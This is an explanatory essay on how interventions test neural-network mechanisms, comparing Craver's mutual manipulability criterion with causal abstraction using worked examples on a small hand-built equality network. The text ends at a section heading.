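# Causal abstraction and mutual manipulability as tests of how a neural network works

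## Networks as causal models

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Much of this research relies on interventions, in which a researcher changes something inside the network while it runs and observes the effect on the output. Causal abstraction and mutual manipulability are two standards for deciding what such experiments establish. Mutual manipulability comes from the philosophy of neuroscience, where Carl Craver proposed in 2007 that a part belongs to the mechanism of a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. Causal abstraction comes from work on causal models and is more demanding. It requires a hypothesised algorithm, a mapping between parts of the network and steps of the algorithm, and matching results when a researcher intervenes on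 both.

Both standards address when evidence from interventions shows how a network works, and not only which of its parts matter. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an intervention can establish that a component affects the output without revealing its job, because several accounts of the job may predict the same effect. In an example they borrow from birdsong, suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, while permanent damage to the same region disrupts it only temporarily. The sudden silencing disturbs circuits further downstream, so the immediate loss of song is poor evidence about what the region itself does.

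### Variables, functions and hard interventions

A neural network is a calculation done in stages, called layers. Each layer produces a row of numbers called activations. To get one activation, the computer multiplies the activations of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum. This function is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same, while the activations vary with the input. Running the calculation once from input to output is called a forward pass.

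Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers in one sense already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since its weights and functions account for everything it does, but don't understand the principles at work. Reading information off the activations doesn't provide that understanding either. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to recovering a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might do it, but that would not show that the pond represents the word. To find out whether a network uses some piece of information, researchers have to change that information and observe the effect.

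The theory of causal models makes this idea of changing something exact. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a set of possible values and a function that computes its value from the values of certain other variables, its parents. If there are no loops, one can run the model by starting with the variables that have no parents and working forward. A hard intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. The variable then keeps that value whatever its parents' values are, and the usual functions use the new value to compute everything downstream. Supplying an input is a hard intervention on the variables without parents.

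A neural network fits this definition exactly. Its activations are the variables, and the function that determines each one is a weighted sum followed by ReLU.

"Causal" is meant here in the sense of the philosopher James Woodward's interventionism, where X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. This separates causation from correlation. Falling air pressure moves a barometer and also brings a storm, so the barometer predicts the storm, but pushing the needle by hand will not bring rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists what Woodward requires of an intervention on X. It must take complete control of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as when being given a pill makes patients in a drug trial feel better though the drug itself does nothing. It must not result from something that affects Y by such a route,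 and it must leave Y's other causes as they were. Experimenters on animals struggle to meet these conditions, but meeting them in a neural network takes almost no effort, because a programmer can overwrite a single number and touch nothing else.

### The equality circuit and the equality network

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate their theory with a task that psychologists have long given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects, each either matching or different, and has to judge whether the two pairs are alike in this respect. The correct answer is "yes" for two identical shapes and two identical faces, and also for two different shapes and two different faces. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, but pigeons so far have not.

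An obvious algorithm for the task is a circuit of three gates, the equality circuit. Its inputs A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ are each 0 or 1, and same(x, y) is 1 if x and y are equal and 0 if they are not:

- B₁ = same(A₁, A₂)
- B₂ = same(A₃, A₄)
- C = same(B₁, B₂)

On the input (1,0,0,0), the first pair differs and the second matches, so B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 and C = 0, which means "no". If a researcher uses a hard intervention to hold B₂ at 0, A₃ and A₄ no longer affect it. They are still equal, but C becomes same(0, 0) = 1, which means "yes".

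Geiger and colleagues also give a neural network for the same task, the equality network, whose weights they chose by hand. It has 13 variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four each (here H and K) and one output. The coefficients below are its weights.

| Layer | Functions |
|---|---|
| Input | X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄, each 0 or 1 |
| First hidden layer | H₁ = ReLU(X₁ − X₂)<br>H₂ = ReLU(X₂ − X₁)<br>H₃ = ReLU(X₃ − X₄)<br>H₄ = ReLU(X₄ − X₃) |
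| Second hidden layer | K₁ = ReLU(H₁ + H₂ − H₃ − H₄)<br>K₂ = ReLU(H₃ + H₄ − H₁ − H₂)<br>K₃ = ReLU(H₁ + H₂)<br>K₄ = ReLU(H₃ + H₄) |
| Output | Y = ReLU(K₁ + K₂ − 0.99K₃ − 0.99K₄) |

The answer is "yes" if Y is zero or less and "no" if it is positive. For the earlier input (1,0,0,0), only H₁ is active in the first hidden layer, giving (1,0,0,0). In the second, K₁ and K₃ are 1 and ReLU changes K₂ from −1 to 0, giving (1,0,1,0). The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the network's answer is "no", like the circuit's.

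The sum H₁ + H₂ is 1 when the first pair differs and 0 when it matches, and H₃ + H₄ does the same for the second pair. All 16 inputs therefore fall into four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | K₁, K₂, K₃, K₄ | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| different | same | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| same | different | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 0, 0, 1, 1 | ReLU(−1.98) = 0 | yes |

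The last two weights are negative, though at least one text version of the paper mistakenly shows them as 0.99. With +0.99, the last row would come out at 1.98, which would wrongly mean "no". The minus sign also appears in the larger network on which this one is based, where Geiger and colleagues write the corresponding factor as −(1 − ε), with ε a small number.

In the 2025 paper, H₁ and H₂ together correspond to B₁, H₃ and H₄ together correspond to B₂, and Y corresponds to C. Causal abstraction tests whether this correspondence holds under intervention.

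### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention on a network is ablation, which means knocking out a component and measuring how much worse the network does. Neuroscientists learn from brain lesions in much the same way. Because an activation must have some value, knocking out a component means replacing its activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on some other input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes the constant that does the least damage. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), these methods aim to measure a component's causal importance, not to trace how components act on one another.

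Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on a second input. Millière and Buckner describe the usual three runs. A researcher first gives a language model "The capital of France is", gets "Paris" and stores the activations. The second run, on "The capital of Germany is", gives "Berlin". In the third run, the researcher repeats the Germany prompt but overwrites one component's activation with its stored value from the France run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the component carries information that matters for the answer. The prompt used in the patched run, here the Germany prompt, is the base input, and the prompt that supplies the replacement, here the France prompt, is the source input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

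The equality network is small enough to try both by hand. The table shows how many of the 16 inputs the network gets wrong when each hidden variable is ablated on its own.

| Ablated variable | Wrong answers, zero ablation | Wrong answers, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| any one of H₁, H₂, H₃, H₄ | 4 | 8 |
| K₁ or K₂ | 4 | 8 |
| K₃ or K₄ | 0 | 4 |

Six of the eight hidden variables get identical scores, even though H₁ helps to detect a difference in the first pair, H₃ helps to detect one in the second pair, and K₁ compares the two pairs. The scores are correct, but they don't distinguish between these roles.

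Zero ablation makes K₃ look useless, but mean ablation, which fixes it at 0.5, spoils the output on all four inputs where only the second pair differs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that results like these depend on choices researchers often leave implicit, including the replacement value and the measure of success. Patching results also depend on such choices. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the details of the method and got quite different pictures of which components matter.

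Patching K₃ can change the answer, even though zeroing it on every input causes no errors. For example, K₃ = 0 on the base input (0,0,1,0), and the answer is "no". On the source input (1,0,0,0), K₃ = 1. Patching this value into the base run changes the output to ReLU(1 − 0.99 − 0.99) = 0, which means "yes".

The two results are consistent because the experiments measure different quantities. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) derives both quantities for an idealised network whose components add their contributions to a running total. Patching a component shifts the total by its weight times the difference between its source value and its base value. Deleting the component shifts the total by minus its weight times its base value. For K₃ in the example, patching shifts the sum inside the last ReLU by −0.99 × (1 − 0) = −0.99, and deletion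 shifts it by nothing because K₃ was already zero. Khemais proves that neither quantity bounds the other, and constructs cases with several redundant components in which patching any one component flips the decision but deleting any one does not, so patching overstates a component's importance and deletion understates it.

Hu and colleagues cite work on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. When researchers ablate some heads, later parts of the network partly compensate for the loss, by amounts that vary with the input. The measured drop therefore combines the effect of removing the head with the effect of this compensation.

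### Mechanisms, phenomena and components

If ranking a network's parts does not explain how it works, we need to say what would. The usual answer comes from the "new mechanists", philosophers of science who have studied how biologists and neuroscientists explain things since the 1990s. Their definitions differ in detail, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal version that most now accept: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon.

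In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich explain the terms with a roundworm that backs up when someone touches its head. The phenomenon is this response to touch. The components are the parts of the worm that contribute to it, along with their activities, such as sensory neurons firing and muscles contracting. Many parts of the worm don't contribute, so they aren't in this mechanism, even if they are vital to something else. For the same reason, a mechanism is always the mechanism of something the worm does rather than of the worm as a whole.

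Above all, an ablation score leaves out how the parts of a system are organised. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to hold a planned movement in mind during a short delay. The relevant area of the motor cortex exists in both halves of the brain, and neurons on both sides were active during the delay. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. It seems that either side can maintain the plan and restore the other after a disturbance. Showing this required comparing the effects of silencing one side and silencing both.

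Interpretability researchers have adopted this idea of explanation, but the parts of a neural network are harder to work with than a worm's neurons and muscles. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that obvious candidates, such as single neurons and attention heads, often don't correspond to any meaningful function. The equality network avoids this problem by design, but its list of components still depends on the choice of phenomenon. If the phenomenon is the exact value of Y, K₃ is clearly a component, because zeroing it on the input (1,0,0,0) changes Y from 0.01 to 1. If the phenomenon is only the answer, "yes" or "no", zeroing K₃ never changes it but patching K₃ sometimes does, so whether K₃ counts as a component depends on which interventions the test allows.

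## Mutual manipulability as a test for the parts of a mechanism

Craver modelled his criterion on experiments that neuroscientists were already doing. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, illustrate it with research on spatial memory. Researchers record electrical signals in the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, while an animal learns a task. They also interfere with the hippocampus, using drugs or saturating its synapses, and test how well the animal learns. The recordings show that the hippocampus changes when the animal learns, and the interference shows that learning changes when the hippocampus does. Either result alone would be weak evidence that the hippocampus is part of the mechanism for learning, but Craver proposes that the two together are enough.

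### The conditions of 2007

Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) states the proposal with four symbols. S is a system, and ψ (psi) is something the system does. X is a thing inside the system, and φ (phi) is what X does. In the roundworm example, S is the worm, ψ is backing up after a touch on the head, X might be a touch-sensitive neuron, and φ is the firing of that neuron. Craver's name for the relation between a mechanism's behaviour and the parts and activities that make it up is constitutive relevance. As Craver and colleagues restate the criterion, X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if three conditions hold in the circumstances that the explanation is about:

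- X is part of S.
- Some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
- Some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

Both changes must come from ideal interventions, meaning ones that meet Woodward's requirements. Craver states this in two formulas. Under CR1, if an ideal intervention sets φ to φ₁, then ψ takes the value f(φ₁). Under CR2, if an ideal intervention sets ψ to ψ₁, then φ takes the value g(ψ₁). The functions f and g stand for whatever regular dependence the experiments reveal.

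Under a separate condition, a part is irrelevant if changing the part never changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour never changes the part.

Harinen (2014), in *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness*, tries the tests on the brakes of a bicycle:

| Part | Does changing it change the braking? | Does braking change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brake cable | yes | yes |
| Speedometer | no | yes |
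| Mudguard | yes | no |
| Dustcap | no | no |

The reading on the speedometer falls whenever the rider brakes, but switching the speedometer off does not affect the brakes. The reading is a sterile effect, something that changes when the behaviour occurs but makes no difference to it. Craver's own example is the blood flow that brain scanners track, which rises in some regions while a person works on a task. Preventing the rise would not prevent the person from doing the task, so Craver concludes that the blood flow is not part of the mechanism. The bottom-up test, CR1, is meant to exclude sterile effects and anything else that merely goes up and down with the behaviour.

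The mudguard example shows why Craver also needs the top-down test, CR2. If the mudguard's fixings come loose, it can jam the brakes, so a researcher who did only bottom-up experiments might mistake it for part of the braking mechanism. But squeezing the brake lever never loosens the fixings. A firmly attached mudguard is a background condition of braking, and CR2 is supposed to exclude such conditions.

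A part can pass one test and fail the other, as the speedometer and the mudguard do. Craver and colleagues say that such mixed results leave open whether the part is a component, because the 2007 criterion was only ever a sufficient condition. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that Craver still draws conclusions from mixed results in his book, and their main example is the passage on blood flow. They add that Craver wanted to separate good explanations from bad ones by whether they mention all and only the components, which a merely sufficient condition cannot do. They seem to be right about the text, because Craver treats one failed test as decisive in his argument about brain imaging, even though his stated conditions leave blood flow undecided.

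### The fat-handedness objection

In 2016 the criterion met an objection that goes deeper than its wording. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argued that nobody can carry out the top-down half of it. Their example is the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when something touches them. Inside certain cells of the plant, potassium ions escape, the pressure drops and the tissue collapses. Botanists would say that these processes make up the movement. The argument that CR2 can never confirm this has three premises:

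1. The movement cannot change unless at least one of the processes that make it up changes too. Philosophers say that the movement supervenes on the processes.
2. The movement does not cause the processes that make it up, and they do not cause the movement. The relation between a whole and its parts is not causal.
3. An ideal intervention on the movement, with respect to some process in the cells, may affect that process only by way of the movement.

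Suppose a botanist touches a leaf and the plant moves. By the first premise, the touch has also changed something in the cells. The touch could have caused the movement, which then affected the cells; it could have affected the cells, which then caused the movement; or it could have caused the two changes separately. The second premise rules out the first two possibilities, so the touch must have affected the cells by a route that bypasses the movement. By the third premise, it therefore does not count as an intervention on the movement.

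The same argument applies to any whole that supervenes on its parts. Anything that changes the whole also changes some of its parts by another route, so no intervention on the whole is surgical with respect to those parts. Interventions that reach their effect by more than one route are usually called "fat-handed". Bottom-up interventions avoid this problem because a part can change while the whole stays the same.

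If mutual manipulability is necessary for constitutive relevance, then nothing is constitutively relevant to anything, because nothing can pass the top-down test. If it is only sufficient, some things may still be constitutively relevant, but no experiment could establish this by meeting the criterion.

The objection can also be made without the first premise. Craver and colleagues, who take it seriously, reconstruct it from the relation of part to whole alone. They draw on the philosopher David Lewis, who pointed out that saying a whole sentence does not cause the speaker to say its first half, because the two events overlap. In Woodward's theory, however, a successful intervention on one thing with respect to another shows that the first causes the second. Someone who believes in top-down interventions therefore seems committed to saying that wholes cause their own parts. Felipe Romero's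 *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) describes the same tension as an inconsistent triad: Woodward's theory of causation, Craver's criterion, and the arguments against causation between levels.

Bert Leuridan proposed in 2012 to solve the problem by accepting that constitution is a kind of causation. Baumgartner and Gebharter note that this fills every mechanism with causal loops, in which parts and wholes act on each other instantaneously. Woodward loosened the definition of an intervention so that a change in X may also change whatever X supervenes on. This makes top-down interventions possible again, but it also makes the parts and the whole count as causes of each other, which contradicts the second premise. Baumgartner and Gebharter avoid the contradiction by requiring that causes be able to change before their effects do. Even then, if the botanist's touch affects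 the leaf and its cells separately, that alone explains why they change together, and the experiment gives no reason to think that one is made of the other.

Their solution is to treat fat-handedness as evidence. If researchers keep finding new causes of the mimosa's movement, and every one also changes something in the cells, the best explanation is that the cell processes make up the movement. Baumgartner and Casini later developed this idea into a rival account, the No De-Coupling theory. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, instead splits the behaviour into stages in time, so that a part can affect a stage, or be affected by one, without any whole acting on its own parts.

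### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues also turn to time in their 2021 reply. They treat the behaviour as a process that begins with an input, ψin, and ends with an output, ψout, with the parts acting in between. This replaces their picture of a whole that sits above its parts. For the worm, ψin is the tap on the head and ψout is the backward movement.

On this account, an experimenter who runs a top-down experiment by tapping the worm and recording from a neuron intervenes on ψin, not on the worm's behaviour as a whole. ψin comes before the neuron fires and does not contain the firing as a part, so the tap can be an ordinary surgical cause of the firing.

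Harinen had already made the central point, that a supposed relation between two things, a whole and a part, really involves three variables. In the brake example, ψin is the force on the lever, φ is the movement of the cable, and ψout is the pressure of the pads on the rim. In the top-down experiment, one squeezes the lever and watches the cable, and in the bottom-up experiment, one pulls the cable and watches the pads. Even the 2007 book hints at this in its remark that one intervenes on a system's behaviour by setting up the conditions under which it normally occurs. Craver and colleagues credit this redescription of the experiments to Harinen and to Prychitko's *The Causal Situationist Account of Constitutive Relevance* (2019).

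The new criterion goes by the name of matched interlevel experiments, or MIE. It has four conditions, which are jointly sufficient for the constitutive relevance of φ:

- CR1i (inhibition): when an experimenter sets up ψin but prevents or inhibits φ, ψout changes or fails to occur.
- CR1e (excitation): when an experimenter stimulates φ, ψout occurs.
- CR2* (activation): when an experimenter sets up ψin and ψout occurs, φ occurs as well.
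- Matching: the φ-ing in the bottom-up experiments is of the same kind as the φ-ing in the top-down experiment, and their ranges of values overlap.

Craver and colleagues drop the parthood condition because they think it adds nothing once S is just a name for the collection of things involved in the behaviour.

Matching is new, and two examples show why Craver and colleagues added it. Suppose a tap on a worm's head makes a neuron fire in bursts that rise and fall, and driving the same neuron with a steady train of 80 pulses a second makes the worm turn. Both experiments "activate" the neuron, but in different ways, and nobody has shown that the bursts do anything. In the second example, brushing the worm's head makes a neuron fire faster, and making that neuron fire extremely fast can kill it. It doesn't follow that brushing kills neurons by making them fire faster, since brushing never raises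 the firing rate anywhere near that high. Craver and colleagues admit that they cannot yet say in general when two activities are of the same kind or when their ranges overlap enough.

### One hidden unit under the four conditions

A few experiments can test these conditions in a neural network. In the equality network, H₁ is the unit that computes ReLU(X₁ − X₂). When X₁ changes from 0 to 1 and the other three inputs stay at 0, the network answers "no" because the first pair now differs while the second still matches. This is the behaviour to explain, so ψin is the change of X₁ to 1, φ is the activity of H₁, and ψout is the answer "no".

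| Condition | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CR2* | Run the network on (1,0,0,0) and record H₁ | H₁ is 1, and the answer is "no"; on (0,0,0,0) H₁ is 0 |
| CR1i | Run it on (1,0,0,0), but hold H₁ at 0 | Y drops from 0.01 to 0, and the answer becomes "yes" |
| CR1e | Run it on (0,0,0,0), but hold H₁ at 1 | Y rises from 0 to 0.01, and the answer becomes "no" |
| Matching | Compare the values of H₁ in the three experiments | H₁ takes only the values 0 and 1 in all of them |

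H₁ passes, so it is constitutively relevant to this behaviour. The inhibition experiment is a zero ablation on a single input. The excitation experiment is activation patching if the researcher copies the value 1 from the run on (1,0,0,0). In the activation experiment, the researcher changes only the network's input and records the value of H₁.

A sterile effect would pass the top-down recording experiment. For example, the first hidden layer could have a fifth unit that computes the same thing as H₁ but has no connection to the next layer. Both units would be 1 on (1,0,0,0) and 0 on (0,0,0,0), so we could not tell them apart by recording, and we could use either to read off whether X₁ exceeds X₂. But holding the extra unit at 0 or 1 would change nothing, because nothing downstream depends on it.

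Matching matters in networks because a programmer can write any number into a unit. On the input (1,0,1,0), both pairs differ, H₁ is 1 and the answer is "yes". If a researcher overwrites H₁ with 200, the output becomes 199 − 0.99 × 200 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the answer changes to "no". This is similar to the neuron that dies from overstimulation. No input drives H₁ above 1, so the effect is irrelevant to how the network does its task. Activation patching avoids this particular mistake because it inserts a value that the network itself has produced.

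K₁ passes the same four tests on the same inputs. Like the ablation scores, MIE shows that both units matter but not that they have different functions.

### Causal betweenness

Craver and colleagues pair MIE, a rule about evidence, with a thesis about what constitutive relevance is. They hold that being constitutively relevant to a process means lying causally between its input and its output, so the input helps to produce φ and φ helps to produce the output. The three experiments test these causal links, which is supposed to explain why passing them is enough to establish constitutive relevance.

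The thesis is close to Harinen's "causal inbetweenness", a name he says Craver suggested. But Harinen accepts that the relations between the whole behaviour and its parts are causal, whereas Craver and colleagues hold that no causal relation crosses levels, because ψin and ψout are the boundaries of the process and not the process itself. Baumgartner and Casini object that constitution then becomes just another case of causation.

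Craver and colleagues also want betweenness to consist in an actual process, not just a pattern of what would change if something else did. In 1956 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to define betweenness by probabilities. Roughly, a middle event raises the chance of the outcome and makes the earlier event irrelevant to it. Wesley Salmon objected with cases where success comes "the hard way". If a football bounces off the referee's head into the goal, the bounce lies between the kick and the goal even though it made a goal less likely. For Craver and colleagues, the results of interventions are good evidence for a continuous process, but the process does not consist in those results.

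MIE may not be sufficient evidence for such a process. Baumgartner and Casini construct a system with two paths from input to output, each through a different part, and a background condition that determines which links work. One part responds to the input only in one setting of the background and affects the output only in other settings, so no influence passes all the way through it. Yet the part meets all four conditions if an experimenter happens to record it in the first setting and interfere with it in the others. A comparable case would be a unit in a language model that reacted to the subject of a sentence only in French texts and affected the answer only in English ones.

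This is a good counterexample to the criterion as written. A researcher can guard against it by keeping the background the same in every experiment and comparing each run with a control. The tests on H₁ did this, with X₂, X₃ and X₄ set to 0 throughout. This is harder with a large language model, because the rest of the prompt is part of the background and researchers usually average over many prompts.

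### What the experiments miss

Craver and colleagues never offered MIE as a necessary condition, and they give two examples of components that it cannot detect. The first is a kidney. Humans have two, and each can regulate the concentration of the blood by itself. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates and the concentration usually does not change, so CR1i fails even though both kidneys were regulating it before the surgery.

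K₃ in the equality network is in the same position. On the input (0,0,1,0), only the second pair differs, and the answer is "no". Switching X₁ to 1 makes both pairs differ and changes the answer to "yes". In the second hidden layer, this switch turns K₂ off and K₃ on, and either change alone would be enough to change the answer. Holding K₃ at 0 therefore leaves the answer at "yes", and "no" returns only if K₂ is also held at 1. So K₃ fails the inhibition test but passes the other three conditions, and MIE does not settle whether it is a component. The 2007 version of the criterion does count K₃ as a component, because it requires only that some change to the part changes the behaviour, and patching K₃ does this.

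The other example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fitting in the frame that holds the spindle on which the pedal cranks turn. Here pedalling is the input and forward motion is the output. The spindle passes every test. Pedalling turns it, and turning it directly drives the bicycle. The bracket passes only the inhibition test. Removing it stops the rider from moving forward, but there is no way to drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket, and pedalling doesn't change it. The bracket is useful only because it stays fixed, and according to Craver and colleagues, every mechanism relies on stable structures of this sort.

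Unlike the kidneys, which are a problem only for the experiments, the bracket is also a problem for the thesis of betweenness. Pedalling does not affect the bracket, so it is hard to see how the bracket could lie causally between the pedalling and the motion. Craver and colleagues answer that the bracket takes part in an event that lies between them, the turning of the spindle. Baumgartner and Casini reply that gravity, the wind and the friction of the road also take part in such events, though no one would call them components of a bicycle. The obvious way to count the bracket as a component but not the wind is to require that components be parts of the bicycle, but MIE dropped that parthood condition. Craver and colleagues concede in their conclusion that there may be more than one way to lie between an input and an output.

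A neural network's weights play the role of brackets. Setting the weight from K₁ to Y to zero makes the network answer "yes" on all four inputs where only the first pair differs, so the calculation depends on that weight. But no input changes the weight, so no top-down experiment will detect it. If the weights count as components because the calculation depends on them, then the computer's power supply counts as one too. Craver's original condition that X be part of S would have excluded the power supply and kept the weights.

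## Constructive abstraction: mapping an algorithm onto a network

Matched interlevel experiments show that H₁ and K₁ both matter to the equality network's answer, but not what each one does. Causal abstraction tests what they do, starting from a guess about the algorithm.

Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. It has three hidden neurons and always gets the sum right, but it might add the first two numbers and then the third, or the last two and then the first, or work in some less orderly way. Suppose we guess that it starts by adding the first two numbers and stores their sum in a particular neuron. On the input (1, 3, 5), this partial sum is 4 and the answer is 9. On (4, 5, 6), the partial sum is 9. If we run the guessed algorithm on (1, 3, 5) but replace its partial sum with the one from (4, 5, 6), we get 9 + 5 = 14. So if the guess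 is right, copying the neuron's activation from the network's run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 3, 5) must make the network output 14 too.

Constructive abstraction defines this exactly. It covers algorithms whose steps each correspond to several neurons, and it requires the algorithm and the network to match under every intervention in a large set.

### Cells and forgotten variables

To map an algorithm onto a network, a researcher assigns each of the algorithm's variables a group of network variables, called its cell. Cells cannot be empty or overlap. The ban on overlap is restrictive because trained networks often use the same neurons for several pieces of information. The mapping leaves out any network variables that are not in a cell.

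For each cell, the researcher then chooses a function that maps the values of the cell's network variables to a value of the algorithm's variable. The function may be partial, so that some combinations of network values map to nothing, but every value of the algorithm's variable must have at least one combination that maps to it.

For the equality network, the mapping looks like this:

| Circuit variable | Cell | Function |
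|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ | X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄, one each | keeps the value as it is |
| B₁ | H₁ and H₂ | (0,0) becomes 1; (1,0) and (0,1) become 0 |
| B₂ | H₃ and H₄ | (0,0) becomes 1; (1,0) and (0,1) become 0 |
| C | Y | zero or less becomes 1; a positive number becomes 0 |
| none | K₁, K₂, K₃, K₄ | forgotten |

Geiger and colleagues write the function for B₁ as a test of whether H₁ and H₂ are equal. This gives the right result for the three pairs in the table, the only pairs that any input produces, but it would give the wrong result for (1,1). With H₁ + H₂ = 2 and a matching second pair, Y would be 2 − 0.99 × 2 = 0.02, so the network would output "no", as if the first pair differed. The function therefore has to translate (1,1) as 0, like (1,0) and (0,1), or leave it untranslated, as the table does.

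In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) defined constructive abstraction for causal models in general, using functions that have no such gaps. The equality network needs these gaps. The previous section described overwriting H₁ with 200, a value it never reaches by itself. Suppose (200,0) needed a translation. If the second pair of objects matches, the network answers "no", so (200,0) would have to mean that the first pair differs. But if the second pair differs, the network also answers "no", so (200,0) would have to mean that the first pair matches. No function can give it both meanings. Geiger and colleagues allow partial functions, which can leave such values untranslated.

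Forgotten variables still play a part in the network's computation. K₁ passed all the tests for constitutive relevance, and without the second hidden layer no signal would reach Y. Forgetting this layer only means that the circuit has no variable for it. In the circuit, C depends directly on B₁ and B₂, and the steps the network takes between them and C are left out.

### Translating states and interventions

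*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the researcher's choice of cells and their functions determines everything else. Applied cell by cell, the functions turn a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. This map is called τ (tau). For example, on input (1,0,0,0), the equality network has H = (1,0,0,0), K = (1,0,1,0) and Y = 0.01. τ drops the four K values and turns the rest into A = (1,0,0,0), B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 and C = 0, which is the state the circuit reaches on the same input.

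A second map, ω (omega), translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Setting a whole cell to some combination of values becomes setting the algorithm's variable to the translated value. For example, setting H₁ and H₂ to (0,0) becomes setting B₁ to 1. Setting them to (1,0) or to (0,1) are different interventions on the network, but both become setting B₁ to 0.

Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ by a general rule. They use τ to translate every state that the low-level model could be in under an intervention. If the results are exactly the states that some high-level intervention allows, ω maps the low-level intervention to that one. In one of their examples, 99 people vote on a proposal, and a simpler model keeps only the number of "yes" votes in each of three groups of 33. Fixing all 33 votes in a group fixes its total, so this intervention has a translation.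 Making one person vote "yes" has no translation, because the group's total could still be anything from 1 to 33. An intervention on the total would fix it at a single number, and leaving the total alone would also allow 0.

In the equality network, this rule causes a problem for interventions on half a cell. Holding H₁ at 0 allows the pairs (0,0) and (0,1), so B₁ could be either 1 or 0. Taken literally, the rule translates this into no intervention on the circuit. But on the input (1,0,0,0), holding H₁ at 0 changes the network's answer from "no" to "yes", while the circuit's answer stays "no". Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only interventions on whole cells. The same experiment is still allowed if the researcher describes it as setting both units to 0, since H₂ is already 0 on that input.

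### The commuting condition

An algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a network, under a given mapping, if the following equation holds for every intervention i that ω translates:

τ(Network(i)) = Algorithm(ω(i))

Network(i) is the complete state of the network after a run with intervention i, and Algorithm(ω(i)) is the complete state of the algorithm after a run with the translated intervention. On the left side, we run the network with the intervention and translate the result into a state of the algorithm. On the right side, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. Both routes must end in the same state. When they do, mathematicians say that the diagram of the two routes commutes.

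For example, we can take the base input (1,0,0,0), for which the answer is "no", and replace B₁ with its value on the source input (1,1,0,1), whose first pair matches. On the source input, H₁ and H₂ are both 0. H₄ is 1, but it belongs to the cell for B₂, so we don't use it here. We run the network on the base input with H₁ and H₂ held at (0,0), and the circuit on the same input with B₁ held at 1.

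| Stage | Network | Network, translated by τ | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | X = (1,0,0,0) | A = (1,0,0,0) | A = (1,0,0,0) |
| First hidden layer | H = (0,0,0,0) | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1 | B₁ = 1 (held), B₂ = same(0,0) = 1 |
| Second hidden layer | K = (0,0,0,0) | forgotten | no counterpart |
| Output | Y = 0 | C = 1 | C = same(1,1) = 1 |

The last two columns agree in every row, and both models now output "yes". In the final state, A₁ and A₂ differ although B₁ is 1. No input could produce this combination without an intervention, so ordinary runs could not test it.

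One successful intervention isn't enough, because the condition covers every admissible intervention. If we set all four inputs and leave Y alone, each of the two hidden cells can either run normally or take one of its three pairs of values, which gives 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 interventions. We don't have to run them all. When the first cell runs normally, H₁ + H₂ is 0 if X₁ and X₂ are equal and 1 if they are not, so the cell translates into same(A₁, A₂), as required. The second cell works the same way. Everything after the first hidden layer depends only on the two sums H₁ + H₂ and H₃ + H₄, each of which is 0 or 1 whether it comes from the input or from an intervention. Y is positive when exactly one of the sums is 1 and zero otherwise, so it always translates into same(B₁, B₂). The equality circuit is therefore a constructive abstraction of the equality network.

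Geiger and colleagues designed the network to make this true. Their larger version has three possible shapes for each object, which gives 81 inputs and 81³ = 531,441 ways to combine one base input with a source input for each of the two hidden cells. They checked it with a program.

### A mapping that fails under intervention

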